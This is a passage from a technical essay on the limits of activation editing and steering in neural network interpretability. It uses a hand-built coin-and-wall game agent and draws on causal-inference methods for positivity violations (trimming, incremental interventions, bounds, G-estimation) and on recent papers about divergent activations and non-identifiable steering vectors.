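Checking whether the edited activation is normal doesn't help. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls an edited activation divergent when it lies outside the support of the activations that the data produce for the intended class. No training frame produces (0, 2), so it is outside the training support in all three networks, even though an ordinary level with the coin in a different place would produce it in two of them.

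These encoders were built by hand, and the argument shows only that edits cannot rule any of them out. How often training produces each kind is an empirical question.

### What each level of access settles

By editing activations, a researcher can answer some questions that the recorded activations and outputs leave open. If the record contains only (0, 0) with output 0 and (2, 2) with output 2, the downstream layers F could be reading the first number, the second number or their average. Running F on (2, 0) distinguishes these possibilities, because the output would be 2, 0 or 1 respectively.

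| The researcher has | She learns | She still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations and outputs for training frames | The joint direction, (2, 2), and the output at each end of it | Which number controls the output, and which cue sets that number |
| The downstream layers as well | The output for every possible activation | Which cue sets the first number |
| The encoder as well, and a frame with only the coin | The activation and output for a coin without a wall | What a wall without a coin does |
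| A frame with only the wall as well | The activation and output for all four combinations | How far the answer holds for frames unlike these |

For a frame with only the coin, the three encoders give (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), so the activations on one such frame distinguish them. The outputs would be 2, 0 and 0, so she could not tell encoder 2 from encoder 3 by output alone. She would still need a frame with only the wall to rule out other encoders. For example, an encoder that gives (2, 0) for either cue alone and (2, 2) for both matches encoder 1 on every frame except those with only the wall.

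A researcher who can edit a network's activations generally has the whole network, including the encoder's weights, and can run it on any input. But she lacks an input that contains one cue without the other, and the edits were meant to make up for that. If she had such an input, she could see directly whether the agent jumps. The activations would then help explain the behaviour, but she would not need an edit to discover it.

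A researcher might grey out the part of the screen that shows the coin, or calculate how the first number responds to tiny changes in the coin's pixels. Both methods still rely on rough separating cases, because they run or analyse the encoder on inputs that differ from the training frames. Greying out a patch may not have the same effect as removing the coin, and the response to tiny changes may not predict the response to its removal. Both methods also require the researcher to know which part of the input is the coin. For the network trained on human ratings, nobody can point to the words that make an answer correct rather than convincing.

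### Assumptions that would fix the labels

She could try to replace the missing frames with an assumption about the encoder. A common one is that the cues' contributions to the activation add up. Let u be the vector that the coin adds and v the vector that the wall adds. Since the activation is (0, 0) with neither cue and (2, 2) with both, additivity gives

u + v = (2, 2).

This rules out encoder 3, but encoders 1 and 2 both satisfy it, with u = (2, 0) and u = (0, 2) respectively. Other values, such as u = (1, 1) and u = (5, −3), also satisfy it. As with the two regression coefficients, there is one equation for two unknowns. Here the unknowns are vectors, so in a layer of 4,096 numbers, 4,096 quantities remain undetermined.

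Further assumptions of the same kind rule out some solutions but still leave more than one. If the two vectors must be at right angles, encoders 1 and 2 still qualify, and so do infinitely many other pairs, such as (2.41, 1) with (−0.41, 1). If each cue may change only one number, only encoders 1 and 2 remain.

A rule of this kind cannot break the tie, because it treats the coin and the wall alike. If it allows one pair of vectors, it also allows the same pair with the cues swapped. It could single out only the solution in which the two vectors are equal, (1, 1) and (1, 1). Minimum-norm regression gave the same even split, which is no better evidence about the agent here than it was there.

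To determine the labels, the researcher needs information that distinguishes the cues. She might measure the coin's direction in other data, such as levels of a second game where coins appear away from walls. If the coin adds (2, 0) there, she can subtract this from the joint direction and get (0, 2) for the wall. This assumes that the encoder responds to coins the same way in both games and that the contributions of the coin and the wall add.

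She needs the second assumption as much as the first. If the network has encoder 3, coins in the second game produce (0, 0) because they appear without a wall. Subtracting that from the joint direction gives (2, 2) for the wall, so she would predict that the agent jumps at a wall without a coin, but the output would be 0 and the agent would not jump.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of "concept slots" to a trained network, so that the output can depend on the input only through the slots. Each slot is a short vector, and training on human labels makes its length show whether a concept such as "climb" or "has yellow belly" is present. One of the three main criteria the paper adds to the training objective encourages additivity, meaning that the slots' separate contributions add up to the total.

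Rountree and colleagues state their own positivity condition, which requires that, for every input that can occur, the distribution of each slot's values given that input has support around the observed values. The condition applies to the alternative slot values that a second model generates during training. For evaluation, they use real test inputs and add an overlap condition, which requires similar inputs on both sides of each comparison. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds by construction, because no path to the output bypasses the slots.

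These conditions concern the effect of the slots on the output, and Rountree and colleagues make no claim about the effect of the input. In their aircraft-control task, a pilot policy has two pairs of opposite concepts, lead or lag and climb or dive. All four combinations appear in the data, so the researchers could compare inputs that differed in only one pair. They found that 94.5% of the effect passed through slots whose concepts were present, compared with 50.0% in an earlier design.

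They could not make the same comparison on photographs of 200 bird species. The dataset assigns its 112 attributes to whole species, so too few test images differed in one attribute and matched in all the others. Instead, they set one slot at a time to its "absent" value and measured the change in output. This measures each slot's effect exactly, as an edit always does, but not how the network would respond to a bird with one attribute changed. If two attributes coincided in every species, their slots would also have identical labels, and those labels could not determine which slot represents which attribute.

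### How much variation the evidence contains

*Position* states the general principle that the variation a researcher can observe or cause limits what she can identify. Its example is the sparse shift autoencoder, a method that learns directions from pairs of texts that differ in some way. When the texts vary enough, the method provably recovers the separate concepts that changed, up to order and scale. But if every change in sentiment comes with a change in topic, it cannot recover the two separately. The coin game's joint direction, (2, 2), is mixed in the same way.

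The same paper gives the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. A magnet reveals the difference between them, but looking at them, weighing them and picking them up does not. An activation edit is also a new kind of interaction, and it reveals things about the network that no log contains, such as which number F reads in the three-encoder example. But it changes the activation, not the cues in the frame, so it can't show how the encoder responds to each cue.

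*Position* applies the same reasoning to steering. If adding a vector reliably makes a language model more honest, the experiment identifies the effect of adding that vector at different strengths. It doesn't show that the model uses the vector as its variable for honesty, because the vector may mix several concepts or not be unique. The paper recommends checking whether the vector works on other kinds of data and whether it affects only what it should. In the coin-and-wall example, the first check helps only if the other data separate the coin from the wall.

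Researchers often blur this distinction. In a pilot study of 50 papers, *Position* compared 186 claims with the evidence behind them and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and the paper acknowledges that using them this way may be a convention of the field. The loose wording does not show that the findings are wrong.

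### Control without a label

One reply is that researchers don't always need the label. *Position* attributes this pragmatic view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose judging work on a network's internals by what it achieves. The researcher picks a test task where success would bring her closer to her real goal. If the method succeeds, she doesn't need to prove that it found the network's own variables.

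*Position* answers that success on a test task is informative only if explanations that would fail at the real goal would also fail the test. But it also accepts that some tasks need more identification than others. Editing a single fact may require knowing the exact direction for that fact, while steering may require knowing only the block of directions that a group of related concepts share.

The three encoders show when each side is right. Suppose the designers want to stop the agent jumping at the end of ordinary levels. Setting the first number to 0 does this with any of the three encoders, so a label such as "removing the coin" would not make the edit more useful to them.

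Now suppose they want the agent to respond to the coin wherever it appears. They might rewire the downstream layers to read the second number instead of the first. On training frames the two numbers are equal, so the agent's behaviour there would not change with any encoder. On levels where the cues separate, the results would differ:

- With encoder 1, the rewiring would turn an agent that follows the coin into one that follows the wall.
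- With encoder 2, it would do the reverse, as the designers hoped.
- With encoder 3, it would change nothing. No change to the downstream layers could help, because a frame with only the coin produces the same activation as an empty one.

The rewired agent would pass a test on levels like the training levels in all three cases. So the pragmatic approach works when the cues will stay together in use, or when the test separates them. Designers concerned about a proxy cue are usually worried that the cues will separate in use but not in the test.

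Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, measured how a test can miss an error of this kind. Their method trains one network to compress an activation into a code that carries no information about a chosen concept, and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's value. To steer, they rebuild the activation with a different value. The theory assumes the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, and they simulated what happens when it is not.

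In the simulation, each activation depended on three random numbers and on a concept with four possible values. A setting α controlled how strongly the first random number influenced the concept. At α = 0 the two were independent, and at α = 1 the first number determined the concept. The second case is a deterministic positivity violation because a low first number never occurred with the concept's highest value. Simai and colleagues had written the rule that produced the activations, so they could compute what each activation should have become after steering and compare that with the actual result.

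| α | Error against the correct activation | Error if the activation is left unchanged | Steered activations that a classifier assigned to the target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.533 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 0.143 | 1.540 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 | 100% |

The error grew almost nineteenfold, while the classifier's score did not change. The classifier had learned to recognise the concept's value, so its score did not reflect whether steering had preserved the rest of the activation. Even at α = 1, the error was only 13% of the error from not steering, so the network extrapolated fairly well to combinations it had never seen. The simulation probably made this easier, because part of each activation held the three random numbers and the concept in separate positions. With a real network, the correct activation is unknown, so only the classifier's score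 would be available.

### Two ambiguities that separating cases would not remove

Researchers have found other reasons why a successful edit may not have a unique meaning. One concerns steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that many different vectors can have the same effect on a network's output. For small edits, the change in output is approximately

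α · J · v,

where α is now the steering strength, v is the vector and J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. If J · v₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same approximate effect. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J. Whenever it contains anything but zero, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

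In the three-encoder example, the null space contains every change to the second number alone, so steering by (−2, 0) and steering by (−2, 5) both lower the output by 2.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two openly available language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and used the average difference in activations at a middle layer as the steering vector. They added random vectors at right angles to it and used classifiers to score the trait in the models' text. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

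Across ten random vectors per trait, the average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. A different method takes the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine between each steering vector and the corresponding one from this method, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27. A larger test with 50 random vectors per trait gave averages from 0.08 to 0.29, some of which exceeded the paper's threshold.

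These results show that different vectors can change a trait score by similar amounts, but not that the added vectors lie in the null space. A vector in the null space would hardly move the logits, the model's raw scores for every possible next word. The paper reports that adding the random vector moved them 85% to 105% as far as steering had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding random vectors moved the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. But a replacement removes one vector and adds another. If all directions had equally large but unrelated effects on the logits, adding a vector would move them about 71% as far as replacing one. The ratios for Qwen are 67% to 73%, about what we would expect if the added directions had as much effect as any others.

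Their estimate of the null space's size has a related weakness. They counted the directions in which activations vary across 200 prompts and found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama. The directions in which activations don't vary need not be the ones that the output ignores, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection. In the coin game, the training activations vary only along (1, 1), but a step along (1, −1) changes the output.

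The null-space argument is sound, but it addresses a different problem from the coin and the wall. It shows that several steering vectors can have the same effect, and the researcher can work out which ones are equivalent from the downstream layers alone. Those layers don't help her determine which of several possible meanings a single vector has, which is the problem with the coin and the wall. Either problem can occur without the other. If F returned both numbers of the activation instead of only the first, its null space would contain only zero and no two steering vectors would be equivalent, but the three encoders would still differ in which cue each number registers. If the training levels had included coins without walls and walls without coins, she would know what each number registers, but F's output would still not depend on the second one.

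The other ambiguity is that an edit can control the output through a connection that the network doesn't make. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, with a hypothetical added neuron that records the subject's gender but feeds into nothing. Suppose the activation consists of this neuron's value and a second value that makes the verb plural when it is positive. "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1), so both get a singular verb.

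Patching along the diagonal replaces the average of the two numbers for "the man" with the average for "the woman" and leaves the difference between the two numbers unchanged. The average rises from −2 to 1, which adds 3 to both numbers and gives (0, 2). The verb becomes plural because the edit has fed a signal that only distinguishes the inputs into one that only controls the output. The result misleadingly suggests that the network uses gender to choose the verb.

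Sutter and colleagues prove that such an edit exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another controls the output, and the groups are compact enough relative to the distances involved. The two directions can even be at right angles. More examples that separate gender from number would not remove the problem, since ordinary English already refers to both men and women in the singular and the plural.

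Sutter and colleagues also found a case that researchers could easily have mistaken for a real mechanism. A hypothesis from an earlier benchmark was that language models add two-digit numbers using an internal variable for carrying the one. The team trained an edit that appeared to control this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, for example changing the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. They then deleted the two directions that the edit used. The model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly needed them for addition. Deleting two random directions left accuracy at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the team treats the result as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use those directions.

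## Questions that can still be answered when combinations are missing

Epidemiologists can't edit patients the way researchers edit a network's activations, so they handle missing combinations in other ways. They exclude patients without overlap, estimate the effect of a different intervention, report a range of possible answers, or use a model to extrapolate to the missing combinations. Most of these methods need some overlap in the data, and the coin game has none.

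### Leaving out the cases without overlap

The simplest response, called restriction or trimming, is to drop the strata in which one treatment is missing and estimate the effect in the rest. In Zivich and colleagues' invented sample of 246 people, this means dropping a stratum of 15 people who all received the treatment. In the other three strata, treatment changes the rate of Y = 1 by +0.05, −0.19 and −0.24, and the average weighted by stratum size is −0.14. This estimate requires no assumption about the empty cell, but it applies to only 231 people.

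When a treatment can take many values, someone has to decide which values count as supported. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, studied children in Zambia and Uganda who took the HIV drug efavirenz. Children break the drug down at different speeds, so some rarely reach a high concentration in the blood and others rarely reach a low one. For each kind of child, the supported set S(L) contains the most common concentrations, enough of them to cover a chosen share of such children, for example 95%. The trimmed estimand for a concentration a is then

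E[Yᵃ | a is in S(L)].

Bao and Schomaker also define the non-overlap ratio, a diagnostic that measures the share of the population for whom a is not in S(L). The trimmed estimand exists only if this ratio is below 1.

In the coin game, the ratio for "coin in view" is 0.5, because half the frames have no wall and those frames never show a coin. The ratio for "no coin" is also 0.5. Both trimmed averages therefore exist (0.9 and 0.1), but their difference, 0.8, is the same as the unadjusted comparison, because no frame supports both values.

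Trimming can also do harm when the cues rarely appear separately. If 1% of frames show only one cue, the probability of a coin is 0.99 with the wall and 0.01 without it. A researcher who drops every stratum where the coin's presence or absence has a probability below 0.05 would discard the whole log, including the 100 frames that could distinguish a coin-only agent from a wall-only one.

The counterpart for activation edits is to keep only those that produce an activation some training frame produces. In the simplified game with three possible encoders, the activation is (0, 0) with neither cue and (2, 2) with both. Patching one number gives (0, 2) or (2, 0), which no training frame produces. The only edits left replace the whole activation, so they switch both cues at once.

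### Changing the odds of treatment

Instead of dropping people, a researcher can ask about a smaller change. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposed multiplying each person's odds of treatment by a factor δ. If π is the probability that a person with certain covariates receives the treatment, the new probability is

π* = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π).

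| Original probability π | New probability, δ = 1.5 | New probability, δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Substituting the extreme values shows why the top and bottom rows never change. If π = 0, the formula gives 0 / (0 + 1) = 0. If π = 1, it gives δ / (δ + 0) = 1. People whose treatment is certain keep it, so the researcher never needs to know what would have happened to them otherwise. Under consistency and exchangeability, the average outcome after the change is

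ψ(δ) = E[π*(L) · E[Y | A = 1, L] + (1 − π*(L)) · E[Y | A = 0, L]],

and any empty cell has a weight of zero.

The approach is most useful when people receive treatment repeatedly. Kennedy calculates that a randomised trial with ten yes-or-no treatment decisions would need nearly 12,000 patients to have a 99% chance of including every possible sequence. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) reviews the method and makes the same case for studies with many time points. Kennedy acknowledges that the results describe how outcomes vary with the amount of treatment and are less useful for recommending who should get it.

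In the coin game every probability is 0 or 1, so the average jump rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for every value of δ. A plot of ψ(δ) would be flat, as it would be for a treatment with no effect, so a researcher who hadn't checked for overlap could mistake one case for the other. If 1% of frames separate the cues, the plot becomes informative again. At δ = 100 the average jump rate rises to 0.70 for an agent that responds only to the coin and stays at 0.50 for one that responds only to the wall.

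Some interventions with this name substantially change even extreme probabilities. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied 38,477 New Zealanders who did not attend religious services. Only 2–3% of such people start attending in a given year, so the data could not show what would happen if everyone attended. The study instead divided each person's probability of *not* attending by five, which raises a 3% chance of attending to 1 − 0.97/5, or about 81%. Multiplying the odds by five, as in Kennedy's formula, would raise it only to 13%.

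The two versions also treat a probability of zero differently. Dividing the probability of not attending by five gives a person who would never attend an 80% chance of attending, but the data contain no such people who attended. This version therefore still depends on positivity. Bulbulia and colleagues checked which shifts their data supported and rejected a ten-fold one. In the coin example, their version would put coins in 80% of the frames that have no wall.

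### Moving both cues together

A modified treatment policy changes each person's treatment by a rule that starts from the value the person would otherwise have had, such as "reduce every exposure by 20%". Positivity then requires only that the new values occur among people with the same covariates. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies*, point out that researchers can design policies to meet this condition. For example, a policy might shift a person's exposure only if the new value stays within the supported range. Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and Williams (2023), in *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies*, also present these policies as a way to choose estimands for which positivity is more plausible.

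When exposures are correlated, the choice of policy matters a great deal. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* analyses exposure to seven classes of pesticide and later high blood pressure among 259 mothers in Salinas, California. Five of the classes had pairwise correlations from 0.70 to 0.88. It compares cutting all seven exposures by the same percentage with cutting only one class, the neonicotinoids, and checks whether each woman's new exposures lie within the range of combinations in the data.

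| Policy | New exposures within the range of the data |
|---|---|
| Cut all seven classes by up to 20% | At least 97% |
| Cut neonicotinoids alone by 5% | About three quarters |
| Cut neonicotinoids alone by 20% | Just over half |

Of the ten policies the researchers tried, only cutting all seven pesticide classes together stayed within the data. That policy keeps the usual proportions between the pesticides, so we can't tell from it which of them matters. Cuts of up to 11% changed the rate of high blood pressure by an estimated half a percentage point at most, and for larger cuts the interval included zero.

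The counterpart for a network is an edit along the joint direction, within the range that ordinary frames cover. In the simplified game, a researcher takes a frame with both cues and subtracts s · (2, 2) from its activation, where s is between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the activation becomes (0, 0), which all three encoders produce for a frame with neither cue. The output falls from 2 to 0, as it would if both cues were removed from the frame, whichever encoder the network has. The edit therefore measures the combined effect of the coin and the wall, but not the effect of either one alone.

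She should still check the values in between. At s = 0.5 the activation is (1, 1), which lies between the two training activations, but no training frame produces it. In a real game, a coin and wall only partly on screen might produce something like it. A real activation would also depend on the terrain and the enemies, so she would need to confirm that the shifted activations resemble those from frames with neither cue.

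Bao and Schomaker's "most feasible intervention" also stays within the data. Everyone receives the target dose if it is supported for them, and the nearest supported dose if it isn't. A frame without the wall supports only "no coin", so it stays as it is even when the target is "coin". The feasible average is 0.5 whether the target is a coin or no coin, which gives the same flat line as before.

Applied to activations, the rule would replace an unsupported activation with the nearest one from training. The patched activation (0, 2) is 2 units from both (0, 0) and (2, 2). If the tie-breaking rule picks (2, 2), the edit leaves a frame with both cues unchanged, and if it picks (0, 0), the edit removes both.

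### Reporting a range

A researcher who wants to keep the original question can report bounds. Without assumptions, the coin's effect lies between −0.1 and 0.9, which is too wide to be of much use. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* narrows such ranges by limiting how fast the average outcome can change. If c is a supported combination of treatment and covariates, c′ is an unsupported one and μ is the average outcome at each, then

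μ(c) − K · distance(c, c′) ≤ μ(c′) ≤ μ(c) + K · distance(c, c′).

This is a Lipschitz condition. The researcher chooses the number K, and the range widens as K increases or as c′ moves further from the data. Combinations inside the supported region get ordinary estimates.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data with two correlated treatments, using sample sizes from 500 to 5,000 and 500 simulated datasets per setting. The policy cut one treatment by 30% and left the other unchanged. A standard estimator, which extrapolates without warning, gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value in as few as 60% of datasets. It did worst when the treatment had a hard lower limit, and larger samples did not reliably help. The intervals based on bounds contained the true value in at least 95% of datasets in every setting, but their coverage depends on K. With K at half its correct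 value, coverage was still 97%. At a quarter, it fell to 93%, and most settings were below 95%.

In the pesticide study, K = 0.15 limited the change in the probability of high blood pressure to 15 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. For neonicotinoids alone, the standard method's interval excluded zero at every reduction in exposure, but the bounds excluded zero only for reductions below 5%, where most of the new exposures were still within the data.

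The same method gives little help with the coin. If the researcher assumes that adding or removing the coin, with the wall held fixed, changes the jump rate by at most K, then for any K between 0.1 and 0.9 the coin's average effect lies between −0.1 and K. The upper limit is just the one she assumed. The pesticide researchers could choose a plausible K by looking at how steeply the outcome changed within their data. Here, the coin takes only one value in each stratum, so there is no slope to look at.

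Bounds are more informative about a network that the researcher can edit, because she can measure F exactly and is uncertain only about the activation that a separating frame would produce. For each assumption, the table gives the range of possible changes in output from removing the coin from a frame with both cues, over all encoders that fit the recorded activations and satisfy that assumption.

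| Assumption about the encoder | Change in output if the coin left |
|---|---|
| None | Any value |
| Both numbers always stay between 0 and 2 | −2 to 0 |
| The same, and the cues' contributions add up | −2 to 0, and the changes for the coin and the wall sum to −2 |
| The same, and the coin adds (2, 0), as measured in a second game | −2 |

A researcher could report the result of her edit along with a line of this table: "Setting the first number to 0 lowers the output by 2. If both numbers stay between 0 and 2, removing the coin would lower it by anything from 0 to 2." Readers could see which part she measured and which part depends on an assumption.

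Some questions would have a narrow range of possible answers even though the cues never separate. Suppose F never makes the agent turn back when both activation numbers are between 0 and 2. If the activation for a lone coin lies in that region, the agent will not turn back when it sees one, whichever encoder it has. With two numbers, the researcher could check F's behavior in the region by running it on a fine grid. With 4,096 numbers, she could try only a tiny fraction of the region, so she would need a proof about F or another assumption.

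### Extrapolating through a model

Some methods, such as G-estimation, give one answer for the whole population by assuming that a pattern in the data continues where data are missing. Aryaie, Sharifi and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality*, used G-estimation to study muscle loss in 553 dialysis patients. They estimated that patients with declining muscle mass throughout would survive 0.57 times as long as patients without such a decline, while two standard models gave 0.84 and 0.91. They note that G-estimation can remain unbiased when positivity fails, because it extrapolates to combinations with no data by assuming that no confounder changes the size of the treatment's effect. They attribute the difference between the methods to confounders that change over time, so their results do not test the extrapolation.

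For a single treatment decision, G-estimation looks for the effect ψ that solves

Σ (A − π(L)) · (Y − ψA) = 0,

where the sum runs over all the people in the sample. Y − ψA is the outcome each person would have had without treatment if the effect were ψ. The right ψ leaves this quantity unrelated to treatment among people with the same covariates.

In the invented sample of 246 people, the solution is about −0.14. The 15 people in the row with no untreated cases don't affect the estimate, because for them A and π(L) are both 1. To two decimal places, the estimate matches the one from trimming, but the researcher now claims it for all 246 people, which requires assuming that the effect is the same in every row. The estimates in the three usable rows run from +0.05 to −0.24. Chance could explain that spread in a sample this small, but she can't tell from the data whether the effect is the same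 in the fourth row.

In the coin game, A equals π(L) in every frame, so each term of the sum is zero and every value of ψ solves the equation. Assuming a constant effect lets a researcher apply an estimate from one stratum to another, but here she can't get an estimate from any stratum.

Recent work tries to limit extrapolation or make it more flexible. Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, start from the fact that many methods predict an outcome as a weighted average of observed outcomes. To predict the value at x = 3 from measurements at x = 1 and x = 2, a straight line gives the measurement at 2 a weight of 2 and the measurement at 1 a weight of −1. Negative weights are a sign that the prediction relies on the line continuing beyond the data. Arbour and colleagues choose the weights wᵢ by minimising, in its simplest form,

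‖Σ wᵢXᵢ − x*‖² + λ Σ wᵢ² + γ Σ |wᵢ| · ‖Xᵢ‖,

where x* is the set of covariates at which the researcher wants a prediction and the last sum includes only the negative weights. The first term penalises a mismatch between the weighted data and the target, the second penalises noisy weights and the third penalises extrapolation. With γ = 0, extrapolation costs nothing, and a very large γ forbids negative weights altogether.

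One simulation used ten data points with two covariates and a target outside the range of the points. When the true outcome was linear, the error grew steadily with γ, because a larger γ allowed less extrapolation and extrapolating along a straight line was correct. When the true outcome was 2X₁² + X₂ + X₁X₂, the error was lowest at an intermediate γ, so some extrapolation reduced the error and too much increased it.

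Since a researcher rarely knows which case she is in, they recommend reporting results over a range of γ. They did this for a trial of 1,271 people that compared methadone with buprenorphine for opioid addiction. Hispanic women who had used both amphetamines and benzodiazepines were under-represented in the trial. When the penalty was small, the estimates for these women matched those from linear regression. As γ increased, the estimates moved towards zero, and some changed sign, from favouring methadone to favouring buprenorphine. The trial data were not enough to determine which drug was better for this group.

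*Estimating PATE under positivity violations* (Maßmann, 2026) uses regression trees where the treatment groups overlap and splines (smooth, flexible curves) to extend the results to where they don't. In simulations with many covariates, a version with smoother trees gave more precise estimates and better coverage than its predecessor. Such methods need a trend to extend, and in the coin game the coin's effect has no trend.

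### Measuring how far an estimate extrapolates

In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), Gary King and Langche Zeng proposed checking whether a target lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. A target inside the hull is a weighted average of data points with no negative weights, while a target outside it requires extrapolation.

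If we write each frame as (coin, wall), the data points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the hull is the straight line between them. A coin without a wall is (1, 0), which is off the line, so the check correctly flags it. Arbour and colleagues' diagnostic, the share of total weight that is negative, would miss it. If the weights must sum to 1, the closest match to (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), with half the weight on each kind of frame. No weight is negative, so the diagnostic is 0. The predicted jump rate for a lone coin is 0.5, which has no support in the data. The problem shows up only in the mismatch between (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), so a researcher should report both this mismatch and the share of negative weight.

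The hull check can also pass combinations that never occur. For example, the activation (1, 1) is inside the hull of (0, 0) and (2, 2), although no training frame produces it. In high dimensions, the check tends to fail almost everything. A layer with 4,096 numbers needs at least 4,097 recorded activations before their hull has any volume. With fewer, an ordinary new frame will nearly always fall outside the hull. The pesticide researchers had a milder form of this problem, with eight dimensions and fewer than 100 women in each group. When they built the hull from only part of the sample, as their theory requires, the intervals became 4 to 28 times wider.

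### What each response costs

| Response | What the researcher gives up or assumes | Result in the coin game |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | The answer leaves out some of the population | No frames remain |
| Multiplying the odds of treatment | The answer is about a change in how often people get the treatment | 0.5 for every δ |
| Changing both cues together | The answer does not separate the cues | Jump rate is 0.8 higher with both cues than with neither |
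| Bounds | The answer is a range, and narrowing it takes an assumption | −0.1 to 0.9 with no assumption |
| G-estimation | The effect is the same in every stratum | Every value fits |
| Weighting with a penalty on extrapolation | The outcome is close to linear | 0.5 for a lone coin, supplied by the weighting rule |

When the cues never separate, only changing both cues together and reporting bounds still give a defensible answer. The other responses need some overlap in the data, and a few frames where the cues separate can make some of them useful again. With 1% separation, G-estimation has a single solution, and Kennedy's curve differs between the coin-only and wall-only agents.

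## Experiments on networks pushed outside their normal activations

An edit can put a network into a state that no training input produces, as patching (2, 2) to (0, 2) does in the simplified coin game. Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han, Alexa Tartaglini and Christopher Potts studied how often edits do this and when it matters in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. It first appeared in 2025 and was part of the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

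### Patching leaves almost any set of activations

Their proof concerns patches that replace some of an activation's numbers and keep the rest. Suppose a class of inputs produces two-number activations that fill a disc of radius r. One activation lies at the right-hand edge of the disc and another at the top. Patching the first number of the right-hand activation into the top one gives a point r to the right of the centre and r above it. This point is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

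A set of activations is patch-closed if every patch between two members gives another member. Grant and colleagues prove that a set of any shape is patch-closed exactly when it contains every combination of the values that its separate numbers take. A set containing every combination is patch-closed because a patch only recombines those values. Conversely, a patch-closed set must contain any combination (t₁, t₂, …, t_d) of values that occur separately. Some member has t₁ as its first number. Patching in t₂ from a member that has it as its second number, then t₃, and so on, gives a member of the set at each step and ends with the full combination. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are patch-closed, so discs, ellipsoids and tilted boxes are not.

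This condition closely resembles positivity, which requires every treatment to occur with every covariate value. The activations (0, 0) and (2, 2) violate the condition, just as the cues violate positivity. The smallest patch-closed set containing both activations adds (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the log would similarly need frames with only one cue to satisfy positivity. However, the theorem guarantees only that at least one patch leaves the set, and such patches could be rare or too small to matter.

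To see what happens in practice, Grant and colleagues tried three common methods on language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions, as in the steering recipe. They used 100 texts and four positions in each.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from them. They compared 2,000 rebuilt activations with natural ones.
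- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to patch so that the network's output follows a researcher's hypothesis. They compared 1,000 activations edited with a variant called Boundless DAS.

Grant and colleagues measured the gap between edited and natural activations with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to form another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They caution that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

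Their comparison also used a natural counterpart for each edited activation, the activation that the edit tried to reproduce. If the coin-game researcher patches the first number, she can measure how far (0, 2) is from the training activations, but not how far it is from the activation for a wall without a coin, because she has no frame with a wall and no coin.

### A unit that only the edit switches on

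Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show how an unnatural activation can mislead. The activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄. Three units read it, and each outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, a rule known as ReLU:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations. Class A's average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and class B's is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the vector that should turn B into A is A's average minus B's, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

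| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
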